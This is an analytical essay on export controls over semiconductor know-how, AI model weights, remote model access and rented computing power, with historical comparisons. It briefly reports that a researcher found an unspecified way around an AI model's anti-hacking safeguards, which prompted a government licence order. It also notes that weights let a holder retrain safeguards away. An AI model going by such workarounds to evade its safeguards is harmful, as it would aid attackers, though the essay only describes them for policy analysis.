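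American companies can also still train Chinese staff on the machines and design software they are allowed to sell. The Bucy report ranks this combination of equipment and know-how well above equipment alone. According to the Congressional Research Service, CXMT, the firm leading China's effort to make high-bandwidth memory, can still buy American chipmaking machines. Staff who learn to run older equipment well can use some of the same skills on newer machines from Chinese suppliers.

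The Bureau of Industry and Security has been granting far fewer licences for sales to companies on the Entity List, which should mean fewer visits from the sellers' engineers. It granted 16 new licences between April and December 2025, mostly for unusual situations such as closing down operations. The Biden administration had granted more than 2,100, the majority for SMIC and Huawei. Listed companies can still hire people who gained their know-how elsewhere.

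Whole teams can also move. Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020 and reportedly transferred some of its research teams and advanced design capabilities to the new company. The Congressional Research Service records that BIS never added Honor to the Entity List, so Honor could again license technology from American and other foreign firms.

Joint ventures and research centres bring foreign and Chinese engineers together for longer than most sales do. The Bucy panel ranked joint ventures third. In 2016, AMD adapted its processor design to pass American export review and contributed it to a joint venture with Chinese firms that BIS later put on the Entity List. Nvidia announced plans for a research centre in Shanghai in May 2025, but few details are public. Since 2025, the United States has banned some American investments in Chinese chip firms and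 required companies to report others, but an American company may still invest in its own Chinese subsidiary in some cases. China also requires foreign firms in strategic industries to take partners with government ties and to locate research in the country.

### Taiwanese, South Korean and Dutch law

The US government depends on other governments to deal with engineers it cannot control. Taiwan and South Korea treat the departure of chip engineers as a security problem, while the Netherlands relies more on ordinary employment law and export controls.

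| Country | Limits on engineers | Main penalties or enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taiwan | People in certain government-funded work on core technologies need permission to visit China, for up to three years after they leave; Chinese companies need permission to operate and recruit | Up to 12 years in prison for stealing core technology secrets for China |
| South Korea | Companies with strategic technologies can sign contracts that bar designated specialists from joining foreign competitors | At least three years in prison for taking core national technology abroad, with a fine of up to 6.5 billion won |
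| Netherlands | Employers can use non-compete clauses, which courts may narrow or cancel | Trade-secret law, and up to eight years in prison for some leaks that help a foreign government |

Taiwan tries to prevent Chinese companies from recruiting its engineers. In 2021 its labour ministry told recruitment companies to remove advertisements for jobs in China, particularly in chipmaking. Investigators have also raided Chinese companies that hired engineers through disguised local offices. By March 2025 they had looked into more than 100 cases of suspected illegal recruitment, which suggests that Chinese companies kept trying despite the enforcement.

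Taiwan's harshest trade-secret penalties cover a list of core technologies, which includes chip processes at 14 nanometres and below. An engineer who moves to Shanghai without taking any secrets may commit no crime. Proving that someone used a particular secret can also be hard, because another factory may adapt the method to its own machines until it looks quite different.

South Korea gives companies more power to restrict engineers' moves to competitors. In 2024, a Seoul court ordered a former SK Hynix memory engineer not to work for Micron and set a penalty of 10 million won for each day of violation. Micron is American, so the case shows that these laws protect national industries as well as keeping technology from China. Such restrictions usually end after a year or two, when the engineer's general skill is still current, though their knowledge of a particular process may be out of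 date.

Dutch law concentrates on what ASML and other companies export or service. A Dutch engineer who leaves ASML must keep its secrets and honor any valid non-compete clause, but the Netherlands has no close equivalent of Taiwan's travel permits or South Korea's contracts for designated specialists. European Union rules on technical assistance mainly cover help with weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses. The Netherlands widened its espionage law in May 2025 to punish some leaks of sensitive information that is not a state secret. That law covers harmful help to a foreign government, which may be hard to prove when the new employer is an ordinary company.

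Dutch restraint in controlling engineers' know-how may matter less than it seems, because an ASML engineer's experience is most useful to a Chinese company trying to build its own lithography machine. That company also needs the lenses, light sources and control systems that ASML gets from many other firms. A former TSMC production engineer can be useful sooner, because SMIC already has a factory to improve.

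### The argument over foreign talent

Limits on foreign researchers may push the expertise they are meant to protect towards China. *Hennessy urges Obama to overhaul export controls* reports an early version of this argument from 2009, associated with John Hennessy, then president of Stanford. The argument was that American visa controls had made it harder or less attractive for talented foreigners to come to the United States, or to stay and contribute to its economy.

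Critics often cite Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. The US government took away his security clearance in 1950 because it suspected him of Communist sympathies. It kept him in the country for five years, then let him go to China, where he helped lead the missile programme. Qian was exceptional, so his case is not evidence of what happens to most people, but it shows how much a government can lose by refusing to employ someone it has trained.

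About 90 per cent of Chinese citizens who earned American doctorates in science and engineering between 2000 and 2015 still lived in the United States in 2017, according to an estimate in *The Long-Term Stay Rates of International STEM PhD Graduates* (Corrigan, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2022). A policy that kept all of them out would have denied China the small share who went home, but the United States would also have lost the majority who stayed.

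The proportion who stay may have fallen since. In 2018 the Justice Department began its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also led to prosecutions of academics. *Caught in the crossfire* (Xie and colleagues, 2023) traced scientists of Chinese descent through the addresses on their publications and found that departures from the United States rose by about 75 per cent after the initiative began. In a survey for the same paper of about 1,300 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities, 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country.

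The study is better evidence about prosecutions and suspicion than about export licences. Chinese universities were also offering more money during those years, and the pandemic disrupted careers everywhere. The study looked at researchers who publish, so it leaves out most chip production engineers. It does suggest that restrictions can affect people who never apply for a licence if they conclude they have no secure future in the country.

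A visa refusal and a licence refusal also have different effects. Someone refused a visa doesn't learn what American companies could have taught them, although they may study somewhere else. Someone who has worked in the United States for ten years already has the skill, and may take it to China if a licence refusal leaves their employer unable to give them useful work. Both kinds of restriction can therefore leave America with fewer skilled workers, but restricting new arrivals can keep know-how from China, while restricting experienced staff can send it there.

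Even if most foreign engineers stay in America, a small team with the right experience could save a Chinese factory years, so the stay rate alone does not settle how to treat the most sensitive work. China seems to value such people enough to limit travel by some of its own AI experts. But licensing is a poor way to identify the few who will pass on secrets, because it sorts people by citizenship and residence. Giving someone who already knows the technology a secure job in America will often do more to keep that knowledge from a Chinese competitor than refusing a license would.

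## How the rules treat AI models and remote access

Trained AI models are hard to classify as tools, written instructions or process knowledge. Their weights can be copied like a document, and the models work like tools but can also give some of the advice an experienced engineer would. An engineer can help only one team at a time, while a laboratory can run thousands of copies of a model. A user can also keep asking a model follow-up questions, which is close to the continuing contact that the Bucy panel ranked above engineering documents.

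An AI model can suggest why an etching machine is leaving rough edges, but it was trained mostly on text and code, so it lacks knowledge that factories have kept secret or never recorded. It will therefore probably help a programmer more than a production engineer.

A foreign company could benefit from American AI by obtaining a model's weights, sending questions to the model through an online service, or renting American chips to train and run its own models. US rules treat each differently.

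| What the foreign company gets | What it can do | What the American side keeps | US rule in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Run, copy and alter the model indefinitely, if it has enough chips | The training methods and the team's experience | No entry of their own on the control list |
| Answers from an online service | Use the model for as long as the provider allows | The weights, and the ability to watch users and cut them off | No general licence requirement; Commerce imposed one on two Anthropic models in June 2026, then withdrew it |
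| Rented computing power | Train and run its own models | The chips | Licence requirement for large amounts in data centres outside the United States |

### Model weights

BIS first controlled weights in January 2025, in the AI Diffusion Rule, which also set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The new entry on the control list covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights secret, if their training had taken at least 10²⁶ calculations. At typical efficiency, that much training would take about 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 100 days.

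The control applied worldwide, not only to China (JD Supra, 2025). An American company that wanted to serve Asian customers from a data centre in Singapore would first have had to copy the weights there. That copy is an export even if no customer sees the file, so the company would have needed a licence or one of the rule's exceptions.

BIS exempted open weights, which a developer publishes for anyone to download. The exemption followed the older rule that publication ends the control on written instructions. It was also practical, because nobody can contain a model's distribution once its weights are public (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). But a laboratory still needed permission to send secret weights to Shanghai, even though another could publish equally capable weights without it. The control could therefore deny a rival only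 the advantage that the best closed model had over the best open one.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* also added a "red flag", a warning sign that exporters should investigate, for cloud companies that helped certain foreign customers train a model large enough to fall under the weights control. A customer who trains a model on rented American chips will normally want to transfer the weights to its own country.

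Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule. That month the head of BIS, Jeffery Kessler, told enforcement officials not to enforce it, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The rule remained in the regulations, unenforced, until BIS rescinded it on 19 November 2026 and deleted the entry for weights. Secret weights now seem to be in much the same position as secret training code, with no entry of their own but still subject to the rules on who receives them and for what purpose.

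Rescinding the rule probably did little practical harm. Laboratories already guard their best weights as trade secrets, and thieves would have ignored a licence requirement. The rule would have mattered mainly for lawful transfers, such as hosting a model in a foreign data centre where someone else might steal it.

A control on weights is based on the idea that the finished model contains the know-how. This is true for anyone who only wants to use the model. The recipient can run it without supervision and retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the developer can never take it back. It is less true for a laboratory that wants to build the next model, because the weights come without the training data, the abandoned experiments or the people who ran them. This distinction matters less as models do more AI research, since a stolen model could then help build its successor.

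### The order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Someone who uses a model through an online service sends text to the provider's servers, where the model runs, and gets text back without ever receiving the weights. Before June 2026, American export law mostly let companies decide whom to serve this way, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both chosen not to offer their models in China.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude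 Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying system. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public that week with safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards, and only selected organisations could use it. Reddie reports that an Amazon researcher had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that the government learned of it through Amazon's chief executive. Officials feared that attackers could use the method. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it also affected models that had been on sale for months.

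CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the letter did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice. Checking the nationality of people who log in would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig points out that customers build models into their own software and automated agents, so a request may come from a program working for an employee whose citizenship Anthropic cannot know. Some of these programs also switch to the newest model automatically.

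Anthropic complained that the government had not specified its national security concerns. It accepted that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but said the process should be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick lifted the requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic said the partners were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Anthropic could therefore supply these partners with the version that had fewer safeguards, but the more heavily protected version stayed restricted until Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June.

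Lutnick's first letter cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The EAR let BIS tell a particular company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Critics object that using a model is not the same as receiving technology. Technology in export law must relate to a particular item, and Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not identify one. Someone who asks Fable 5 to find a fault in a program learns about the fault but not how Anthropic trained the model. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that were still on its website, BIS had also advised companies that letting a foreign customer use software over the internet is not an export if the customer receives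 no source code or controlled technology.

The House of Representatives seems to have thought that BIS needed more power. On 12 January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over the internet, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The bill was still pending when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt, so the vote doesn't settle what existing law allows, but it makes the government's reading of that law look ambitious.

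The treatment of foreign employees is even harder to fit into the older rules. Lutnick's second letter referred to "deemed exports", so Commerce apparently thought a foreign engineer in San Francisco received an export by using the model. The deemed export rule does not normally cover compiled programs, and typing questions into Fable 5 is much more like running a program than reading its code.

The order also went far beyond its stated grounds. The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter covered Canadians and Britons as well as Chinese citizens. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The withdrawal left the underlying question open.

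The government still had some reason to worry. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports of the models' hacking abilities supported a finding of risk. A model that writes a working attack on request gives a foreign intelligence agency something valuable without teaching it how to write one, and Congress and BIS developed the definition of technology mainly with teaching in mind. A model's answer could also contain controlled technology, such as a secret recipe for an advanced chip, and sending that answer to Shanghai would presumably need a licence under the ordinary rules.

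As a way of protecting know-how, the order made little sense. Some of the foreign employees it covered had presumably helped to build the models, and losing access took away nothing they knew. It is easier to defend as a control on a dangerous tool, on the assumption that the danger lies in what the model produces for its user. Even then nationality was a poor test, since an American criminal could have used the same way around the safeguards. (A rival can also collect large numbers of answers and train its own model on them, which is called distillation, but a licence rule stops this only if the provider knows who is asking.)

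BIS could do this more carefully. Mayer Brown suggests that it identify the technical features that concern it and publish a temporary entry on the control list, so that every developer would know which models need a licence. The government has also asked developers to cooperate voluntarily. An executive order of 2 June set up voluntary security checks for up to a month before a model's release, and on 26 June another developer said it was limiting initial access to a small group of partners at the government's request. Such measures can keep a new model from foreign users for a few weeks without a decision on whether access is an export, but they depend on the developer's cooperation.

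### Rented computing power

BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over the internet was not subject to its rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips in Shanghai could therefore lawfully use the same chips in Malaysia over the internet. A Chinese laboratory that rents American chips brings its own code, data and staff, and does not need an American to tell it how to train a model.

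The old advice suits a customer who rents computers to run a weather simulation and keeps the forecast. An AI customer can keep a trained model, which it can copy and use for years after the rental ends. Its researchers also learn which training runs fail and why. Renting chips can therefore add more to a rival's know-how than asking an American model questions, even though the American company renting them out teaches the rival nothing.

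The remote-access rule of 19 November 2026 restricts renting by requiring a licence for chips sent to data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. It applies if the exporter knows about this use. The rule also covers customers with headquarters in Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The parent company's location counts, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. BIS reviews licence applications case by case.

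BIS set the threshold at 12 million units on its measure of processing power, equivalent to about 760 H100s at just under 16,000 units each. That is less than a hundredth of the estimated computing power of Huawei's Horinger site. Running 760 H100s for a year would supply roughly a tenth of the calculations that brought a model under the old weights rule, so a Chinese laboratory would need far more than the threshold for a training run of that size.

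A laboratory needs only a few hundred chips for many of the smaller experiments that guide a large training run. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS counts data centres together if they share work over a network, so an operator cannot get under the threshold by dividing one big service among several buildings. But a laboratory could apparently still rent below the threshold from several unconnected operators. The rule will therefore do more to limit the size of the models that Chinese companies train on rented chips than to stop their researchers from learning through small experiments.

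Attaching the licence to the chips lets BIS avoid some of the trouble it had with the Anthropic order, because shipping a chip abroad is plainly an export. It also lets BIS follow the chips after the first sale. If a data centre in Thailand bought its chips for local customers and later offers a large share of them to a Chinese company, it now needs a licence for the change of use. BIS has also removed the usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of American content.

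BIS has a weaker basis for applying the rule to data centres that were already serving Chinese customers. They have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS seems to be relying on their need for more chips later. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements contestable.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos on social media or products in an online shop, because they "do not pose the same national security threat." The exemption spares a large and mostly harmless business, although China considers recommendation algorithms sensitive enough to restrict their export. But engineers who keep thousands of chips working together for a recommender gain experience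 that would also help them run a large training job. The operator must also be able to tell which kind of work its customer is running, which is getting harder as the two increasingly use similar models.

A second exemption concerns the new licence requirement for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling. Companies headquartered in the United States don't need this licence if the exporter files reports, which *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly. An American cloud company can therefore keep supplying its own data centre in Malaysia, but it would still need a licence if it knew that the centre would provide more than the threshold to Chinese companies.

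The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because Nvidia exports nothing when it sells a chip to a data centre in Texas. American data centres account for about 13 per cent of China's remote access to American AI chips, according to research by the Center for Technology and Statecraft described in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026). ByteDance seems to account for most of this. The researchers expected it to be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips by the end of 2026, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000. Each of these chips has more than twice the processing power of an H100, so the central estimate is well above Horinger's capacity.

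Some of that computing may serve TikTok's American business, in which ByteDance still owns 19.9 per cent, rather than Chinese AI research. The Remote Access Security Act would probably let BIS regulate the rest, because it covers foreigners' use of controlled items wherever the items are. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, advises cloud companies that they will probably have to check their customers more thoroughly.

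Jensen Huang of Nvidia told a Senate committee on 3 December that there is "largely no difference" between using the chips remotely and possessing them. That is mostly right for training a model, but a cloud provider can cut off a tenant, whereas an owner can use a chip in private for as long as it lasts. The American government can also gather intelligence more easily inside its own borders, and Rogelberg cites an analysis by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, that gives this as the likely reason Chinese companies prefer to rent elsewhere. This is a case for still letting them rent some chips in America, where the government can see more of what they do than it can in a data centre in Malaysia. If the government later reversed that policy, it could cut off ByteDance's access within days, but ByteDance would keep the models it had already trained and its engineers would keep their experience.

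## What earlier bans and technology transfers achieved

The main American controls on AI chips date from 2022, so it is too early to know their long-term effects, but historians can assess those of some older bans and transfers. Britain tried for more than a century to keep its skilled workers and machines at home, and the Western allies tried to keep advanced technology from the Soviet Union for most of the Cold War. These bans show how well a government can stop technology from spreading abroad. Two large transfers, from the West to Japan in the nineteenth century and from the Soviet Union to China in the 1950s, are better evidence of how much tools, written instructions and tacit know-how each help the country that receives them.

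### British workers and machines, 1719 to 1843

Eighteenth-century British law restricted tools, documents and people. A 1719 Act penalised skilled workers who left for rival countries and the agents who recruited them. Parliament later banned the export of textile machines, and in the 1780s it added equipment for metalworking, papermaking, glassmaking, pottery and leatherwork. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) also lists a 1799 law against recruiting coal miners for work abroad. By 1789 it was illegal to export even a drawing of a textile machine, according to Lehigh University's *Samuel Slater*.

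The Board of Trade, which coordinated these efforts, had too few customs officers and informants to make them work. Jeremy concluded from its records that the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post about Jeremy's article, adds that smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance against discovery. Jeremy also quotes a letter that Samuel Mearbeck, an emigrant cutler, sent home from Boston in 1817. American customs officers had asked him how he got out of England with his tools without swearing a false oath, and he answered with a line of poetry saying that the blame for an oath lies with whoever imposes it.

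Foreign governments helped people evade the bans. *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer*, a history of Anglo-French rivalry, describes how France kept bringing over key British workers, machines and methods after the 1719 Act. *Industrial Policy and the Great Divergence* (Juhász and Steinwender, 2023) lists France and the early United States among the countries whose governments smuggled blueprints and machines and hired British engineers.

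The best-known emigrant was Samuel Slater, who had learned cotton manufacturing as an apprentice in England. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *How Industrial Espionage Started America’s Cotton Revolution*, he memorised all he could about Richard Arkwright's water-powered spinning machines and sailed to New York in 1789 with no documents. That December he offered his services to Moses Brown, a merchant in Providence, Rhode Island.

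Brown already had money, local craftsmen and a spinning frame. According to City Journal, two Scotsmen who had seen Arkwright's system directed the building of the frame, but neither had real experience of running a mill, and the machine worked poorly. Slater built new machinery with the help of Brown's craftsmen, and the mill opened in 1790. Atlas Obscura treats the popular story of a lone genius as a myth and reports that the United States processed over 40 times as much cotton in 1835 as in 1790.

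Slater brought Brown an accurate design, which he had memorized, as well as the experience of working in a mill. Brown's craftsmen might have managed with a good set of drawings, which British law had made hard to get, so this case doesn't clearly show whether Brown had lacked written instructions, skill or both.

These records also can't show how much of the American delay the bans caused, though they probably caused some of it. Arkwright opened his first water-powered mill in 1771, so the Americans were about 19 years behind, but the War of Independence took up eight of those years. *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, Jeremy's earlier study of the Philadelphia region, attributes the timing to a mixture of market forces, technical constraints and deliberate efforts to help or hinder the transfer.

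Parliament let skilled workers leave from 1824 but kept the ban on exporting textile machinery until 1843, though it allowed some machines out under licence. For those 19 years, a British mechanic could legally move to France and build a machine that his old employer could not legally ship there. The mathematician Charles Babbage complained in *On the Exportation of Machinery* that the ban sacrificed the interests of machine makers. Other critics thought it would encourage foreigners to develop their own machines, according to Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution*. Nvidia now makes much the same argument about chips.

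Slater could rebuild Arkwright's machines because American craftsmen could make the parts. An engineer who had memorised an EUV lithography machine could not rebuild it in China without ASML's suppliers. An AI researcher is more like Slater, and could carry a training method abroad in memory and use it wherever there are enough chips.

### The Soviet Union under CoCom

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to agree on what they would not sell to the Soviet bloc. Its members eventually included Japan and most of NATO, and it lasted until 1994. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) uses CoCom's record to judge the present controls on China.

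The Soviet Union obtained much of what CoCom banned. In 1963 the KGB set up a department to acquire Western technology. By the early 1980s it had about a thousand agents working on this worldwide, including some 60 near Silicon Valley. In 1982 the CIA's deputy director said that intelligence operations had supplied about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology the Soviet Union had acquired.

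Western companies knowingly supplied some of the technology the Soviet Union acquired. American and West German-based firms helped build the most advanced Soviet chip factory. Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold computer-controlled milling machines that a Leningrad shipyard used to make much quieter submarine propellers. The machines gave the buyer a new ability quickly, presumably because much of the skill needed to shape the metal was built into them and their controls.

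Chips were much harder to copy. Lind and Mastanduno cite the historian Chris Miller, who argues that copying guaranteed that the Soviet chip industry would stay behind. Soviet engineers needed years to reproduce a Western chip and equip a factory to make it, and by then Western firms were selling better ones. If copying always takes five years, the copier stays five years behind, however many chips its spies steal. If chips also double in power every two years, the copier's best chip is less than a fifth as powerful as the newest one.

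Lind and Mastanduno attribute the Soviet Union's technological lag more to its economy than to CoCom's export controls. Factory managers had to meet production quotas, and installing a new process could make them miss one. Soviet industry had few consumers demanding better products and weak links with potential suppliers of parts and materials. Military laboratories had the best people and equipment, but little of what they learned reached civilian factories.

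The Soviet chemical industry supports this explanation, because Western companies were willing to supply it with plants. The economist Philip Hanson, who studied Soviet purchases of Western technology, found that the imports led to continued dependence instead of self-sufficiency. The managers of one Soviet plant made British suppliers change the instruction "open valve A" to "open valve A using both hands, three times counterclockwise". They had the equipment, the manual and the suppliers' help, but were unwilling to use their own judgement.

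Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from CoCom: controls tend to grow, they leak, and they cause quarrels among the countries that impose them. The controls grew partly because the Soviet army could use civilian goods. Officials had considered a truck factory on the Kama River harmless enough to receive Western equipment, but in 1979 some of the units that invaded Afghanistan used its trucks. American politicians could also gain support by calling the controls too weak. In the 1980s the Pentagon still insisted on controlling personal computers that were on sale all over the world.

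One leak in the controls tended to lead to others. During the détente with Moscow in the 1970s, CoCom members made thousands of exceptions a year. Toshiba at first refused to sell its milling machines to the Soviet Union, but reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling similar ones. France later said that its machines were only "slightly above" the limit and that CoCom "did not work very well".

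The worst quarrel followed the declaration of martial law in Poland in 1981. The United States imposed sanctions on Poland and the Soviet Union and applied them to European companies while Western Europe was pursuing a pipeline project with the Soviet Union. European governments told their companies to ignore the sanctions and fulfil their contracts. These countries were military allies of the United States and did at most 10 per cent of their trade with the Soviet bloc. China is now the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, so their governments have more to lose from restricting trade with it.

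CoCom probably slowed the Soviet Union down. Hanson reached that conclusion about Soviet military capabilities, and Lind and Mastanduno accept that the controls plausibly contributed to the Western lead when members coordinated them well. Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years.

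The Pentagon later calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 years between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. Lind and Mastanduno rightly treat this as a failure of enforcement. But it is also evidence that the controls were worth having, because stolen technology could have saved the Soviet Union about six years only if the lack of it had been delaying Soviet progress by years. The figures are rough, though. Mountain's estimate is hard to reconcile with the later one, and both came from officials whose department wanted stronger controls.

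Soviet planners' reluctance to adopt new methods is a poor guide to how Chinese AI companies will behave, because these companies compete for customers and have good reason to improve on what they copy. The delay involved in copying applies to them more directly. AI models improve at least as fast as chips did, so a laboratory that only reproduced last year's American model would stay behind, although it could reproduce a model much faster than Soviet engineers could equip a chip factory.

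### Soviet steel plants in China

In the 1950s the Soviet Union helped China build the "156 Projects", large industrial complexes that finally numbered 139 and cost the equivalent of about 45 per cent of Chinese GDP in 1949. Accidents and a political quarrel then left otherwise similar steel plants with different kinds of Soviet help. *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) uses these differences to separate the value of machines from the value of training.

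The Soviet and Chinese governments planned 304 steel plants as copies of 14 Soviet ones. Each was supposed to get modern Soviet equipment, blueprints and visits from Soviet experts, who would stay about three years on average to train engineers, supervisors and technicians. Soviet factories could not keep up with the orders, so the Chinese plants started work with old domestic equipment. Fires, floods and railway accidents destroyed some of the machinery meant for China, and the experts' interpreters took longer than expected to learn Chinese. In July 1960, as relations between the two countries broke down, the Soviet Union suddenly recalled its experts and stopped the deliveries.

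By then 98 of the steel plants had received both machines and training, 91 only machines, and 115 neither. Three plants meant to copy the same blast furnaces in Volgograd ended up in different groups. Baotou got its furnace and its experts. Tangshan got a furnace, but the experts had to go home before reaching the plant. A fire destroyed the furnace meant for Taiyuan. An American specialist who visited in the early 1960s found high-quality steel at Baotou and, at Tangshan, workers copying Soviet designs "without thinking" and scrapping an enormous amount of output.

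Giorcelli and Li checked that the three groups of plants had similar output, productivity and staff before the Soviet help was due, and that their output had been on the same trend. They then followed the plants for 40 years. The table gives the differences in steel output.

| Years after the transfer | Plants with machines only, compared with plants that got nothing | Plants with machines and training, compared with plants with machines only |
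| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | No significant difference | 7.9 per cent more |
| 20 | Earlier gain fading out | 19.1 per cent more |
| 40 | No significant difference | 48.7 per cent more |

The advantage from machines alone peaked at 12 per cent after seven years. Productivity followed a similar pattern, and the trained plants did not use more workers, coke or iron than the others. The other industries in the programme had similar results. In 1985, firms that had received both machines and training had 41.5 per cent more value added than firms that had received only machines. The firms with only machines were doing no better than firms that had received nothing.

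The training helped partly because it taught people to run the machines well. Soviet experts showed plant workers how to test the composition of molten metal in two minutes instead of 50, so they could correct a batch before it was finished. Plants that received training also did more preventive maintenance and had fewer breakdowns.

Over the longer term, the trained plants could replace the technology they had received. By the late 1960s the Soviet equipment was out of date. Giorcelli and Li found that trained plants were much more likely to adopt two newer methods, the basic oxygen process and continuous casting, even though China was then almost closed to foreign technology. Some of the experts had encouraged plants to set up their own research laboratories, and the trained plants later opened schools for technicians. Plants that received only machines were no more likely to modernise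 than plants that received no Soviet help.

The plants without training had four decades to learn by running the furnaces, but they never made up for roughly three years of missed instruction. This is strong evidence that people don't automatically acquire process knowledge by owning and using a machine. However, these were state factories with output targets, little competition and very few qualified people. In 1957, fewer than 35 per cent of technical staff in Chinese factories had studied beyond technical middle school. A company with well-educated engineers and a strong reason to improve would probably learn faster.

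The comparison is also weaker evidence about written instructions than it may seem. Giorcelli and Li count blueprints together with machines, so no group of plants received documents alone. The training included classes in mathematics, chemistry and statistical quality control, much of which was presumably in textbooks. Every plant that received training also received machines, so nobody knows what the experts could have achieved with the old furnaces.

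Plant managers in a planned economy also had reasons to exaggerate their output. Giorcelli and Li used internal industry reports that other producers checked, and supported them with separate records of which technologies each plant adopted. They argue that after the Sino-Soviet split, Chinese officials would have wanted to understate the value of Soviet help, which would mean the true effect was larger than estimated.

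Blast furnaces stay useful for much longer than AI chips. A rival that received chips but no training might lose the benefit within a few years, but those years can matter a great deal in AI because a temporary supply of the best chips could let a laboratory train several generations of models. By comparison, a temporary gain of 12 per cent in steel output would not have changed China's position much.

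### Technical books in Meiji Japan

Japan had seen Western machines long before it could make much use of them. American ships brought a working locomotive and a telegraph in 1854, and the country opened to foreign trade in 1858. Yet in 1883, 15 years after the Meiji Restoration brought in a modernising government, manufactured goods made up only about a quarter of Japan's exports. By 1896 the share was around 60 per cent. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025) argue in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* that the change came when it did because Japanese people could at last read technical books in their own language.

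A search of library catalogues in 33 languages found that in 1870, 84 per cent of technical books were in English, French, German or Italian. Someone who read only Arabic could have found 71 technical books. Japanese readers were not much better off, and translators could do little to help because Japanese had no words for many of the machines in these books.

The government had started to deal with this in the 1850s by founding an Institute of Barbarian Books, which produced English–Japanese dictionaries. Translators made new words from Chinese characters that educated readers already knew. For "telegraph" they used *denshin*, which combines the characters for "electric" and "message". The dictionaries also standardized these terms, so a reader who had learned the vocabulary from one book could use it in the next.

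Japan translated eight Western technical books between 1500 and 1860, and by 1900 the total had reached 608. Publishers had little reason to pay for translations that competitors could paraphrase, and at least 74 per cent of the people who translated technical books between 1870 and 1885 worked for the government. By 1890, there were more technical books of all kinds in Japanese than in any other language except English and French.

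To test whether the books mattered, Juhász and colleagues estimated which industries had most to learn from them. They compared the vocabulary of English-language manuals for each industry with that of summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852. If P is the list of word frequencies in the patents and M is the list for an industry's manuals, the score is P·M / (|P| |M|), after giving less weight to words common in all the texts. It is 0 if the manuals and patents share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. Textile yarn scored highest, at 0.146, and lead was among the lowest, at 0.007. The score does not depend on what Japan chose to translate, so it cannot be high just because officials favoured an industry that was already growing.

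From the early 1880s to just before 1910, Japanese industries that scored one standard deviation higher had, on average, export growth that was 12 percentage points a year faster and productivity growth that was 1.2 points a year faster. This link appeared only after Japan had built up its technical library. Until 1890, Japan's exports, like those of the rest of Asia, had been shifting away from the industries that relied most on British technology.

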